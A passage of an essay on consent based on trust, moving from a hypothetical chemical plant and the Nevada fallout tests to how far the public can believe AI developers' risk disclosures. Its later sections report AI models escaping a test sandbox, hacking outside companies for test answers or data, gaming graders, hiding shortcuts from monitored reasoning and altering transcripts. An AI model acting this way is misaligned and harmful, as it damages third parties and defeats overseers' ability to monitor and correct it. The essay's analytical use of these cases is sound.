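Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, agrees that trust-based consent need not be inferior but dislikes treating it as a separate kind of consent. Researchers show that they deserve trust partly by explaining the research carefully. A participant can then say that she trusts them and needs to hear no more. On this view, researchers must still offer the information, even though the participant may decline it.

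Matthew Cote, a physician who commented on Segerdahl's article, objected that patients trust doctors to do what is best for them, but a researcher can't promise that. Nobody knows yet whether the new treatment is better, and the researcher needs participants to finish the project. Cote concluded that trust alone can't justify enrolling people in research if that trust rests on the belief that the doctor seeks only their good. The chemical firm is in a worse position than Cote's researcher, since it never claimed to put the town's interests first.

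### Handing the decision to someone else

*Trustworthiness as information* (2023) argues more directly that trust can take the place of understanding. Dougherty requires consenting people to understand both what someone will do to them and the surrounding facts, such as risks and alternatives. The paper replies that either kind of information can be enough. It then compares consent with delegation, in which one person authorises another to decide for her. Both change what other people may do. Delegation often depends on trust rather than on either kind of information, so the paper concludes that trustworthiness can itself be a kind of information that satisfies the understanding condition.

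Suppose a woman who is moving abroad asks her brother to sell her house. She understands that he is honest and good with money, but she doesn't know who will buy the house or for how much, and she may know nothing about house prices. When he sells it, the sale binds her. If she later thinks the price was low, she can't claim that her lack of understanding means she never agreed to the sale.

The argument is persuasive within limits. Knowing that an adviser is reliable can be more useful than a page of figures one can't interpret. But the woman has to know this about her brother. If she picks a stranger because he has a kind face, she is only hoping that he is trustworthy. So the argument doesn't cover blind trust, and the town still needs a good reason to think that the firm is honest and competent.

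Now suppose that the brother wants to buy the house himself. His sister has left the price to him, and he gains if it is low. The law generally bars an agent from buying property he has agreed to sell unless he tells the owner everything relevant and she then consents. So when the delegate profits from one of the answers, trust is no longer legally enough, and informed consent is required again.

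The chemical firm is like the brother who wants to buy. If the town says "we'll leave it to you whether the plant is safe enough", it asks the party that wants permission to decide whether to grant it. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* argues that trustworthiness is specific to a domain and requires the trusted person to share some interest or value with the person who trusts them. The firm and the town both want to avoid an explosion, but they may disagree about how much to spend on making one less likely.

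People can sometimes delegate a decision to someone who profits from it. Investors let fund managers take a percentage of the gains, which gives the managers a reason to do well. People also delegate within limits. The woman could set a minimum price, ask for two outside valuations or tell her brother to stop at any time. These limits would let her rely on him without being sure of his character, and the town could try something similar.

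### Truthful firms and trusting towns

Whether trust-based consent is valid depends on the firm's honesty and on the town's reasons for trusting it. Suppose the firm says the yearly chance of a deadly accident is one in a million, and the town agrees because it believes this. The figure may be right and the firm may have disclosed everything it should, or the real figure may be one in a thousand and the firm may know it. The town's trust may be justified, perhaps because a public inspectorate has checked many of the firm's statements about other plants and found them true, or it may be blind, based only on the fact that the chairman looks honest.

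| | The firm tells the truth | The firm lies |
|---|---|---|
| The town's trust is justified | Valid on every theory | Invalid on every theory |
| The town's trust is blind | Theories disagree | Invalid, with one complication |

When the firm is truthful and the trust is justified, nobody has much to object to. The firm has met its duties of disclosure, which satisfies Millum and Bromwich, and the town knows roughly how large the risk is, which satisfies Dougherty. The town's grasp of the risk is also justified, which meets the stricter demand of step 4, and someone has shown the trusted party to be trustworthy, as Kongsholm and Kappel require.

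Good reasons for trust are not enough to make consent valid. When the firm lies to a town that had good reason to believe it, the town has done nothing wrong, but its consent is still invalid. It is invalid under both Millum and Bromwich's account and Dougherty's first principle, because the town agreed as a result of the lie. Step 4 fails too, because the town's belief is justified but false, and people who are wrong about a risk by a factor of a thousand haven't grasped it.

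If the town trusted blindly and the firm lied, the firm can't excuse itself under Dougherty's principles by saying that the town should have been more careful, because the firm never made an honest disclosure for the town to ignore. But some people would have agreed whatever the firm said. One of the Danish patients told Wadmann that he would have joined anything he was asked to. A lie to such a person doesn't explain his choice, so Dougherty's first principle doesn't invalidate his consent. The second still may, because the liar knows that the person has no true idea of the risk.

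The hard case is blind trust that happens to be right. The plant is as safe as the firm says, and the firm has hidden nothing, but the chairman would have looked just as honest if he had been lying.

The town understands the little that *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires, so on that view the town's consent is valid. It is less clear whether Dougherty would agree. In one of his cases, a nurse tells a patient that a physician will take a biopsy, and the patient believes it out of trust in the physician. Dougherty counts the consent as valid because the patient can conceive of a biopsy and agree to one, and he calls the patient's belief incidental. But that case concerns what the physician will do. Dougherty says that people need to *know* about major risks, and a lucky guess isn't usually knowledge.

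Israel (2024), in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent*, gives the clearest argument that the consent is invalid. On his view, consent of any kind is valid only if the person giving it justifiably trusts the other party to do what was agreed and nothing more. He borrows Hawley's account of trust, on which the other party's competence and commitment matter but their motives don't. He argues that just as a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, consent without good reason for trust isn't valid, because it leaves to chance whether events will match what the person wanted. In his example, a plumber who comes to clear a blocked drain also fixes several other things without asking. The owner may be delighted, but the plumber did what the owner would have wanted only by chance.

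Israel's condition is about whether people will stay within the limits of a permission, but it seems natural to extend it to whether they have told the truth about a risk. A town that agrees to a plant with a one-in-a-million risk needs a reason to think that the plant it gets will have that risk.

The comparison with knowledge isn't perfect, because people can give permission foolishly. If you lend your car to a stranger because you like his smile, and he brings it back with a full tank, it would be odd to say that he took it without your consent. Israel could answer that the evidence people need depends on what they are risking, since he says that riskier activities require more of it. On that view, consent to the loan is valid because the owner has probably insured the car, while consent to the plant is not, because the plant could kill people. The problem is that the validity of consent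 then becomes a matter of degree, and nobody knows quite where the line is.

The town may have a complaint even though nothing bad has happened. Eyal's *Using informed consent to save trust* describes a nurse who secretly adds a beneficial drug to a sleeping patient's drip after the patient has refused it. The patient will never find out and will probably be better off, but the nurse's act still seems wrong. Unlike the nurse, the firm doesn't ignore a refusal, but the example does show that a good outcome can't by itself make up for missing permission.

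Faulkner argues in his theory of testimony that trust in the right kind of honest speaker can justify a belief, so blind trust could satisfy step 4. But the town couldn't tell whether its consent was valid, because a lie would look the same to it. Consent is supposed to settle who may do what, and it does this badly if the people giving it can't tell whether it is valid.

For a risk of death, the more defensible answer is that blind trust doesn't make consent valid, even when the trust turns out to be right. The firm is at fault because it could see that the town had no grounds for its trust, and it could have waited for an inspector. But it deceived no one, and its fault is smaller than a liar's.

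### A risk whose size comes from the firm

The town could instead admit that it doesn't understand the risk and agree to accept it anyway. Dougherty allows this if people know roughly how large the risk is. The objection is that the town's only source for that information is the firm, so the town would have to trust the firm about how much it could lose by trusting the firm.

The circle matters because the town's overall risk depends on two things, the firm's figure and the chance that the figure is badly wrong. Suppose that the yearly chance of a deadly accident is either one in a million, as the firm says, or one in a thousand. The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied to colliders gives these results:

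| Chance that the firm's figure is a thousand times too low | Yearly chance of a deadly accident, all told |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

In the first three rows, the firm's figure hardly matters, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the figure is wrong. So to estimate the risk roughly, the town mainly needs to know how far to trust the firm. The reasoning would no longer be circular if that knowledge came from a source other than the firm.

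One source is independent evidence of the firm's honesty. Suppose an inspector picks thirty of the firm's past safety statements at random, investigates them and finds them all true. If a tenth of the firm's statements were false, this would happen only about 4% of the time. The town could then reasonably put itself in the second row or better, and agree to a risk of up to about one in ten thousand. For the town to reach the last row in the same way, the inspector would have to check about three thousand statements. The method also works only if the firm is as truthful about explosions as about everything else, and it has more reason to lie about explosions.

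Evidence of honesty can also be staged. Harvey and Laurie (2024), in *Proxies of Trustworthiness*, warn that a con artist is good at producing the signs that attract trust. They examine five things that medical researchers commonly use to show that they deserve trust: consent, anonymisation, public engagement, openness and accountability. Since consent is one of the five, a consent form can itself make people think that the party asking for it is trustworthy. A sign is useful to the town only if a dishonest firm would find it hard to copy. Any firm can hold a public meeting, so a meeting is weaker evidence than giving an outside engineer the keys to the test laboratory, which few dishonest firms would do.

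A second reply is that penalties can justify trust. Israel thinks that a landlord can justifiably trust a stranger who signs a lease for residential use, because a tenant who secretly opened a shop there could be fined or evicted. Patients can trust unfamiliar surgeons for similar reasons. But landlords can see a shop, and patients usually find out which operation they had, whereas a firm's lie about the risk of an explosion at its plant might be discovered only if one happens. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the probability of an explosion within forty years is about 4%. If the firm gains $100 million from the lie, the penalty would have to be at least about $2.5 billion to cancel the expected gain, and a company whose plant has just exploded may not have that much. Smaller penalties could work if inspectors and whistle-blowers made discovery more likely.

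The right to withdraw is a third way to limit how much people stake on trust. A patient in a trial can stop after the first dose, so she doesn't have to trust the researchers for the whole trial from the start. This helps only if a warning comes before the harm and the person acts on it. The Danish patients had the right to leave and knew of strokes among people taking the drug, yet several wanted to join another trial. For a town, withdrawing after an explosion would be too late, but it could approve the plant for five years and reserve the right to close it if an outside inspector finds more than a set number of leaks.

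None of these replies is enough alone, but they work better together because an inspector makes penalties and withdrawal more effective. With all three in place, the town can estimate its risk without trusting the firm's figure, although its estimate will be much higher than the firm's.

### Downwind of the Nevada tests

In January 1951, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began exploding nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert. Over the next eleven years it set off about a hundred above ground. The wind carried radioactive fallout over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The AEC ran the tests and was also responsible for protecting the public from them. It kept much of what it knew about the tests secret.

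Before the first explosion, the AEC announced that it expected no danger outside the test range. In a 1957 pamphlet, it told residents that "your best action is not to be worried about fall-out", and that they shouldn't let reports of high radiation readings on people's Geiger counters bother them. The agency didn't deny that fallout existed. After an especially dirty explosion in May 1953, it asked the people of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors for a few hours. It also thanked residents for accepting the inconvenience or risk "without fuss, without alarm, and without panic", as though they had agreed to it.

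The AEC knew more than it told them. At a meeting in August 1950, before the government had chosen the site, scientists discussed the probability that people nearby would receive slightly more radiation than doctors considered absolutely safe. By the mid-1950s, experts were well aware that radiation could cause leukaemia and genetic damage. In February 1955, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray told his colleagues that they must not let anything interfere with the current series of tests. Some of the agency's failures were closer to honest mistakes. For most of the decade, it concentrated on radiation from outside the body and paid too little attention to radioactive iodine, which fell on pastures, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands.

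Nearly 1,200 people later sued the government over cancers they blamed on the fallout. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the federal court in Utah decided 24 of their claims as test cases and found for the plaintiffs in ten. He held that the government had negligently failed to warn residents adequately of the long-term dangers, to measure their exposure properly and to teach them simple ways to reduce it.

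In 1987, a federal appeals court reversed the judgment. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials made them badly. The court held that this exception covered the AEC's choices about what to monitor and what to tell the public. It did not find that the warnings had been adequate. In 1988, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

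Nobody asked the residents for their consent, although the pamphlet implied otherwise. But suppose the AEC had asked, and they had agreed because they trusted it. Their trust would have been justified, because the agency belonged to an elected government, employed many of the country's best physicists and had told them nothing they could recognize as false. Their consent would still have been invalid on every theory, because the AEC had misled them.

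Some patriotic residents might have accepted the tests even if they had known everything. On Dougherty's first principle, the AEC's silence wouldn't invalidate their agreement to the tests, but it would still matter for smaller choices. A mother who was willing to live near the tests might not have been willing to give her children fresh milk the week after one. The AEC couldn't excuse her children's exposure by pointing out that she chose to give them the milk.

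The three ways out of the circle were also missing in Nevada. The AEC did most of the monitoring, and the main dispute that could have tested its honesty misled people further. More than four thousand sheep died in the region in the spring of 1953, and their owners sued. The AEC denied that fallout was responsible, and in 1956 a judge ruled for the government. In 1982, the same judge concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that decision. Anyone who had treated the 1956 ruling as independent evidence of the AEC's honesty would have been relying indirectly on the AEC.

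People could withdraw only by moving house. Leukaemia usually takes years to appear after exposure to radiation, and other cancers take longer, so a family that waited for signs of illness before leaving would already have received the dose that caused it.

The AEC also had a reason to encourage trust, whether or not it deserved that trust, because calm neighbours made the tests easier to run. Eyal points out that even irrational trust can improve social cooperation, which may be a strong reason to cultivate it. But the AEC's interest in keeping people calm gave them no reason to believe its reassurances.

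The appeals court's ruling meant that the government owed the plaintiffs no damages for its poor warnings, even if those warnings had been negligent. A landlord can trust a stranger partly because the courts will enforce the lease, but the people of St. George had no such protection against their own government. In 1990, 39 years after the first test, Congress apologised and offered $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers.

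## What AI developers tell the public about risk, and what outsiders can check

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have put a much larger public in the town's position. A handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable systems, known as frontier models. They test each model before anyone outside can use it. They know more than anyone else about how it behaves, and they make money if people accept it. The dangers they discuss include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act against their developers' wishes.

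Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, these companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their own work, but outsiders still have to decide how much of it to believe.

### What the companies publish

By late 2026 the companies' accounts of risk came in four main forms:

- A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them.
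- A model report, often called a system card or model card, accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it and what happened.
- A risk report estimates how much danger a company's models pose overall, sometimes including models that only its own staff use.
- A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

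A safety framework is mostly a set of promises, and companies can rewrite them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Openly withdrawing a promise isn't deceptive, but it makes a company's remaining promises weaker evidence of what it will do.

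The index also covers whether a manager can overrule an engineer who reports a hazard, which residents of the town could understand without knowing any chemistry. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. According to the index, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no framework.

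### One claim and its evidence

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that its model Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. A reader would like to conclude that the model won't sabotage monitoring in ordinary use either. For that to follow, three things have to be true:

1. The tests came out as Google says.
2. Google hasn't left out other tests that came out worse.
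3. The model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests.

Readers have to take Google's word for the first two points. Even Google can't be sure of the third, because a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests. By the same arithmetic as for the plant's accident-free years, it takes about 3,000 tests without sabotage to rule out a sabotage rate above one in a thousand, and that result applies only to situations like the ones tested.

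Outsiders with access to the model can design their own scenarios to tempt it into misbehaving. But they can't use Google's internal monitoring systems, so they would have to test the model against an imitation of those systems.

Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it for signs of trouble. The same document describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

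Google deserves credit for reporting this, because outsiders would probably never have found out. But the admission did Google little harm, since it used the accident to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also admitted that, in rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading.

Outsiders can check the general lesson of the accident better than the claim about sabotage. Anyone with enough computing power can apply a similar penalty to a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, and see what happens. But outsiders can't check whether the same accident affected Google's other training runs.

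### What the companies stand to gain and lose

A reassuring report helps a company sell its models, argue against regulation and attract investors. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Two months earlier, markets around the world dipped when four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) attributes the fall to investors' worries about how a slowdown would affect the economy. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that continues.

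Warnings can also be profitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. That is frightening, but it also advertises the system to anyone who has software to defend. Warnings may also lead to rules that suit the companies already in front. If those companies negotiated a slowdown, for example, it could preserve their lead. Olson reports that the White House adviser David Sacks has accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. The investor Gavin Baker was less critical. He thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new regulation, but that it would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

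But the impression that a model is powerful can hurt its developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, on national security grounds within days of its release.

Some warnings also protect the company that gives them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In the United States, investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so companies tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of. Such a warning would probably appear even if the risk were small, so readers can learn little from it about how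 large the risk is.

The firm's engineer in the town had one clear motive, to call the plant safe. An AI company's motives depend on the claim and the audience. It gains most by saying that AI in general is powerful and that its own current model is under control.

### An alarming estimate from inside a company

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models do what people intend), gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported both judgements in its newsletter *AISN #81*.

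The first judgement looks like a statement against interest, since people who believed it might demand strict laws or refuse to buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic was close to selling shares at the time, so a senior employee who cared only about the sale would have been unlikely to volunteer such a number.

It is unclear, though, whether Hubinger's estimate hurt Anthropic slightly overall or helped it. The estimate concerned AI in general, so it reflects on Anthropic's competitors as much as on Anthropic. It also suits a company that presents itself as the careful one, and if AI is that dangerous, Hubinger's own field of research matters a great deal. The case resembles that of the engineer who called the firm's old plant hazardous when the firm wanted a new one.

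Even if the estimate did hurt Anthropic, that would be evidence that Hubinger is sincere, not that he is right. People who worry about extinction are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so many people in those jobs would give high estimates whatever the real risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of them would say "above 10%" if the risk really is above 10%, and 50% would say it if the risk is lower. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a listener who started at even odds that the risk is above 10% should move to about 55%. A layperson also can't check Hubinger's track record, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

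Hubinger's judgement that current models are low-risk is the one that resembles the firm's claim about the plant, because it concerns products that Anthropic sells, and Anthropic gains if people believe it. The judgement needs support of its own, even though candour about the distant danger makes people more inclined to accept it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

A security breach tested the companies' candour more directly. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI then revealed that the attackers were its own models. They had escaped a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking.

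Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That isn't quite true of this one, because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it, so somebody might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI deserves some credit for owning up, but this is weak evidence that it would disclose a failure nobody else had noticed.

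OpenAI's later statements are better evidence of its candour. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that OpenAI's own report showed its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The company also said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test.

Other information came out without OpenAI's help, and perhaps against its wishes. Duball recounts that the *New York Times* obtained company emails and reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. If OpenAI knew of those warnings and left them out of its public account, the omission counts against it.

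Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence of candour. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and discovered that, some months before, its models had got into the systems of three other companies. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment access to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody detected these break-ins when they happened, and no independent institution would have discovered them or made Anthropic disclose them. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by the end of September, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

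The disclosure was honest, but it also counts against Anthropic's competence, because the company hadn't noticed its own models' break-ins. For months, Anthropic could have sincerely said that its models had never attacked anyone, and it would have been wrong.

It also follows that other companies' silence means little. A developer that has reported no break-ins may have had none, or it may not have searched its records. In the safety certificate example, silence was a bad sign only because everyone knew that each firm had a certificate, but nobody outside an AI company knows whether it has searched its records.

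Searching may not be enough either. At a briefing that Gioino covers, Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". The public therefore depends on developers who rely partly on evidence they can't fully check.

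Chan also worried that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how the models are actually used, because companies often run models internally without the safeguards that public versions have. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had been running without the usual safety monitoring when they broke into the three companies. A reader might not realize that a model report describes only one way of running the model.

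### Pauses, resignations and subpoenas

OpenAI has twice announced that it was pausing some work for safety reasons. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

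A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement because it requires a sacrifice that a company with hardly any concern for safety would be less willing to make. The pauses therefore count in favour of OpenAI's sincerity, though two weeks is a small sacrifice after a public scandal. They are weaker evidence of how well it had solved the problem, and a model got out again about two months after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face.

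OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The figure may well be right, but outsiders can't time the system without OpenAI's permission, so the exact number gives readers little more reason to believe the claim than the word "quickly" would.

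The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Giving up a job is a sacrifice, so the resignation is good evidence that Coxon meant the warning. But it is only weak evidence against Anthropic's candour, because Coxon objected to the company's conduct rather than its honesty. Hubinger, who stayed, had also given a high estimate of the danger, so people inside the company can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether they justify carrying on.

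David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more relevant to the public accounts, because he had led the writing of its safety reports. He had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) gives OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know what the reports left out. His resignation counts somewhat against OpenAI, but a broken culture can still produce accurate reports, and a charge that general is hard to check. OpenAI's reply is just as general, and any company would have said much the same. The public would learn far more from a list of omitted tests.

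The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

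The FTC issued the subpoenas to gather information, so they aren't yet evidence for or against the companies' candour. The answers could matter a great deal, because employees didn't write their internal emails to impress the public, and concealing documents from a federal agency can be a crime. If the files match what the companies have published, they will be some of the best evidence yet in the companies' favour, but the public can use that evidence only if the FTC reveals what it finds.

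### The developers' best case

The companies can fairly claim to know the most about their models, so if the public ignored them, it would have to rely on people who know less. President Trump made a similar point when he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

They can add that much of what they publish is voluntary. Anthropic, for example, publishes its models' standing instructions and a description of how it wants them to behave. Most companies in other industries would keep the equivalent confidential. Anthropic also announced three burglaries that it could probably have kept secret, unlike the chemical firm, which never told the town about a failed test. Senior people at these companies have also put their names to warnings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, co-authored a GovAI paper in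 September 2026 on the danger of AI speeding up its own development. Its lead author was Chan, who thinks the public can't completely trust the companies.

This is a good argument, and it justifies more trust than the town owed its firm. But part of it is weakening, because publication is less voluntary than it was. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that several companies produced fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

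The companies' record of admitting failures is also a good reason to believe them when they say that something went wrong, but a weaker reason to believe that nothing else did, because their own searches missed the break-ins for months. Their superior knowledge helps the public only if they share it, and someone outside the companies needs to check whether they have.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to compare the companies. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June. They graded Anthropic highest and Mistral, the leading European company, lowest.

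| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The top three companies did much better at sharing information than at "existential safety", which covers how prepared a company is to keep control of very advanced AI. So in the reviewers' view, these companies are fairly open about risks they haven't learned to control. Their openness is encouraging, but a company can be open about risks and still be dangerous.

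The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The index concludes that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

The index has a largely unavoidable limit as independent evidence, because its reviewers worked from public materials and a survey that five of the companies answered. They could judge the companies' documents more expertly than a layperson and notice gaps and contradictions. But if a company had hidden a bad test result from everyone, all seven reviewers would have missed it. The index appeared in July, and its evidence predates the summer's disclosures. Anthropic's undetected break-ins had already happened when the reviewers graded the company, but they had no way to know about them.

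The institute has a stake too, opposite to the companies', because its mission depends on the idea that AI poses large risks. It also gives companies credit on one indicator for answering its own survey. A low grade from the institute is therefore less surprising than one from an investment bank would be, and its relatively high grades for sharing information are more convincing.

### Auditors, access and payment

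Auditors with access to the companies' internal information would avoid the index's main limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Outside experts would interview the company's staff and examine confidential information, including a model's inner workings and records of its training and the company's decisions. They would then publish their conclusions without revealing secrets, as financial auditors do.

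Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best that anyone did when they wrote, in January 2026. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
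- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally possible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It isn't possible yet either.

So in January 2026, no outside audit could rule out the town's main worry, that the firm is hiding something important. Audits also go out of date because a developer can change its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

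Even when developers give evaluators access, they usually do so under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and whether anyone publishes it. The developer may also be paying the evaluator, who then has a reason to be lenient if they want another contract.

The town's calculation shows how much these arrangements matter. The town began with a 10% chance of a serious hazard, and the firm's own assurance lowered it to 8.2%. Now suppose that an auditor also calls the plant safe. (The figures are again inventions.)

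| Who agrees with the firm | Would pass a hazardous plant | Would pass a safe plant | Chance of a hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor who reads only what the firm supplies | 90% | 95% | 7.8% |
| An auditor who sees everything but holds back half of any bad findings to keep the contract | 60% | 97.5% | 5.2% |
| One of three auditors who see everything, when the firm publishes one favourable report | 49% | nearly 100% | 4.2% |
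| An auditor who sees everything and reports it freely | 20% | 95% | 1.9% |

Even an honest auditor gives outsiders little reason to change their estimate of the risk if she depends on the firm's documents. She is like the guru's follower, who would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Good access helps much less if the auditor fears losing her contract, or if the firm can choose among auditors and publish only the report it likes.

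Real evaluators probably fall between the first and last rows. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, and Anthropic has suggested it as a possible outside evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics object to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many other safety research organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models for their analysis.

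These ties are a reason for caution, but some are more worrying than others. Former employees may know where a company is likely to hide its problems. Free use of a model is a modest benefit, and evaluators need to use the model to test it. A bigger worry is that an evaluator who annoys a developer may be refused access next time. Some evaluators also take money from funders who worry about human extinction, which might push them towards alarming conclusions. These two pressures won't reliably cancel out, since one may be much stronger than the other.

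Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited, and they propose that a nonprofit body oversee auditors under government-approved standards. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to verify companies' safety frameworks.

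Many of the people who recommend audits would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has co-authors who work at METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models. Their stake is less troubling than a developer's stake in its own safety claims, because anyone can assess an argument for audits without access to the developer's private information.

Outside evaluators can add independent evidence, and to some extent they already do. How much they add depends mostly on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" needs to know the terms of the evaluation to judge how much weight to give its verdict.

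### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

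1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found
3. an "independent external auditor", or an evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes problems

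The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties and leaves regulation for later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

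The third layer is the most useful to the public, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, an evaluator could help design a company's controls and then assess them favourably. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the accord is short enough that anyone can check her complaint against it.

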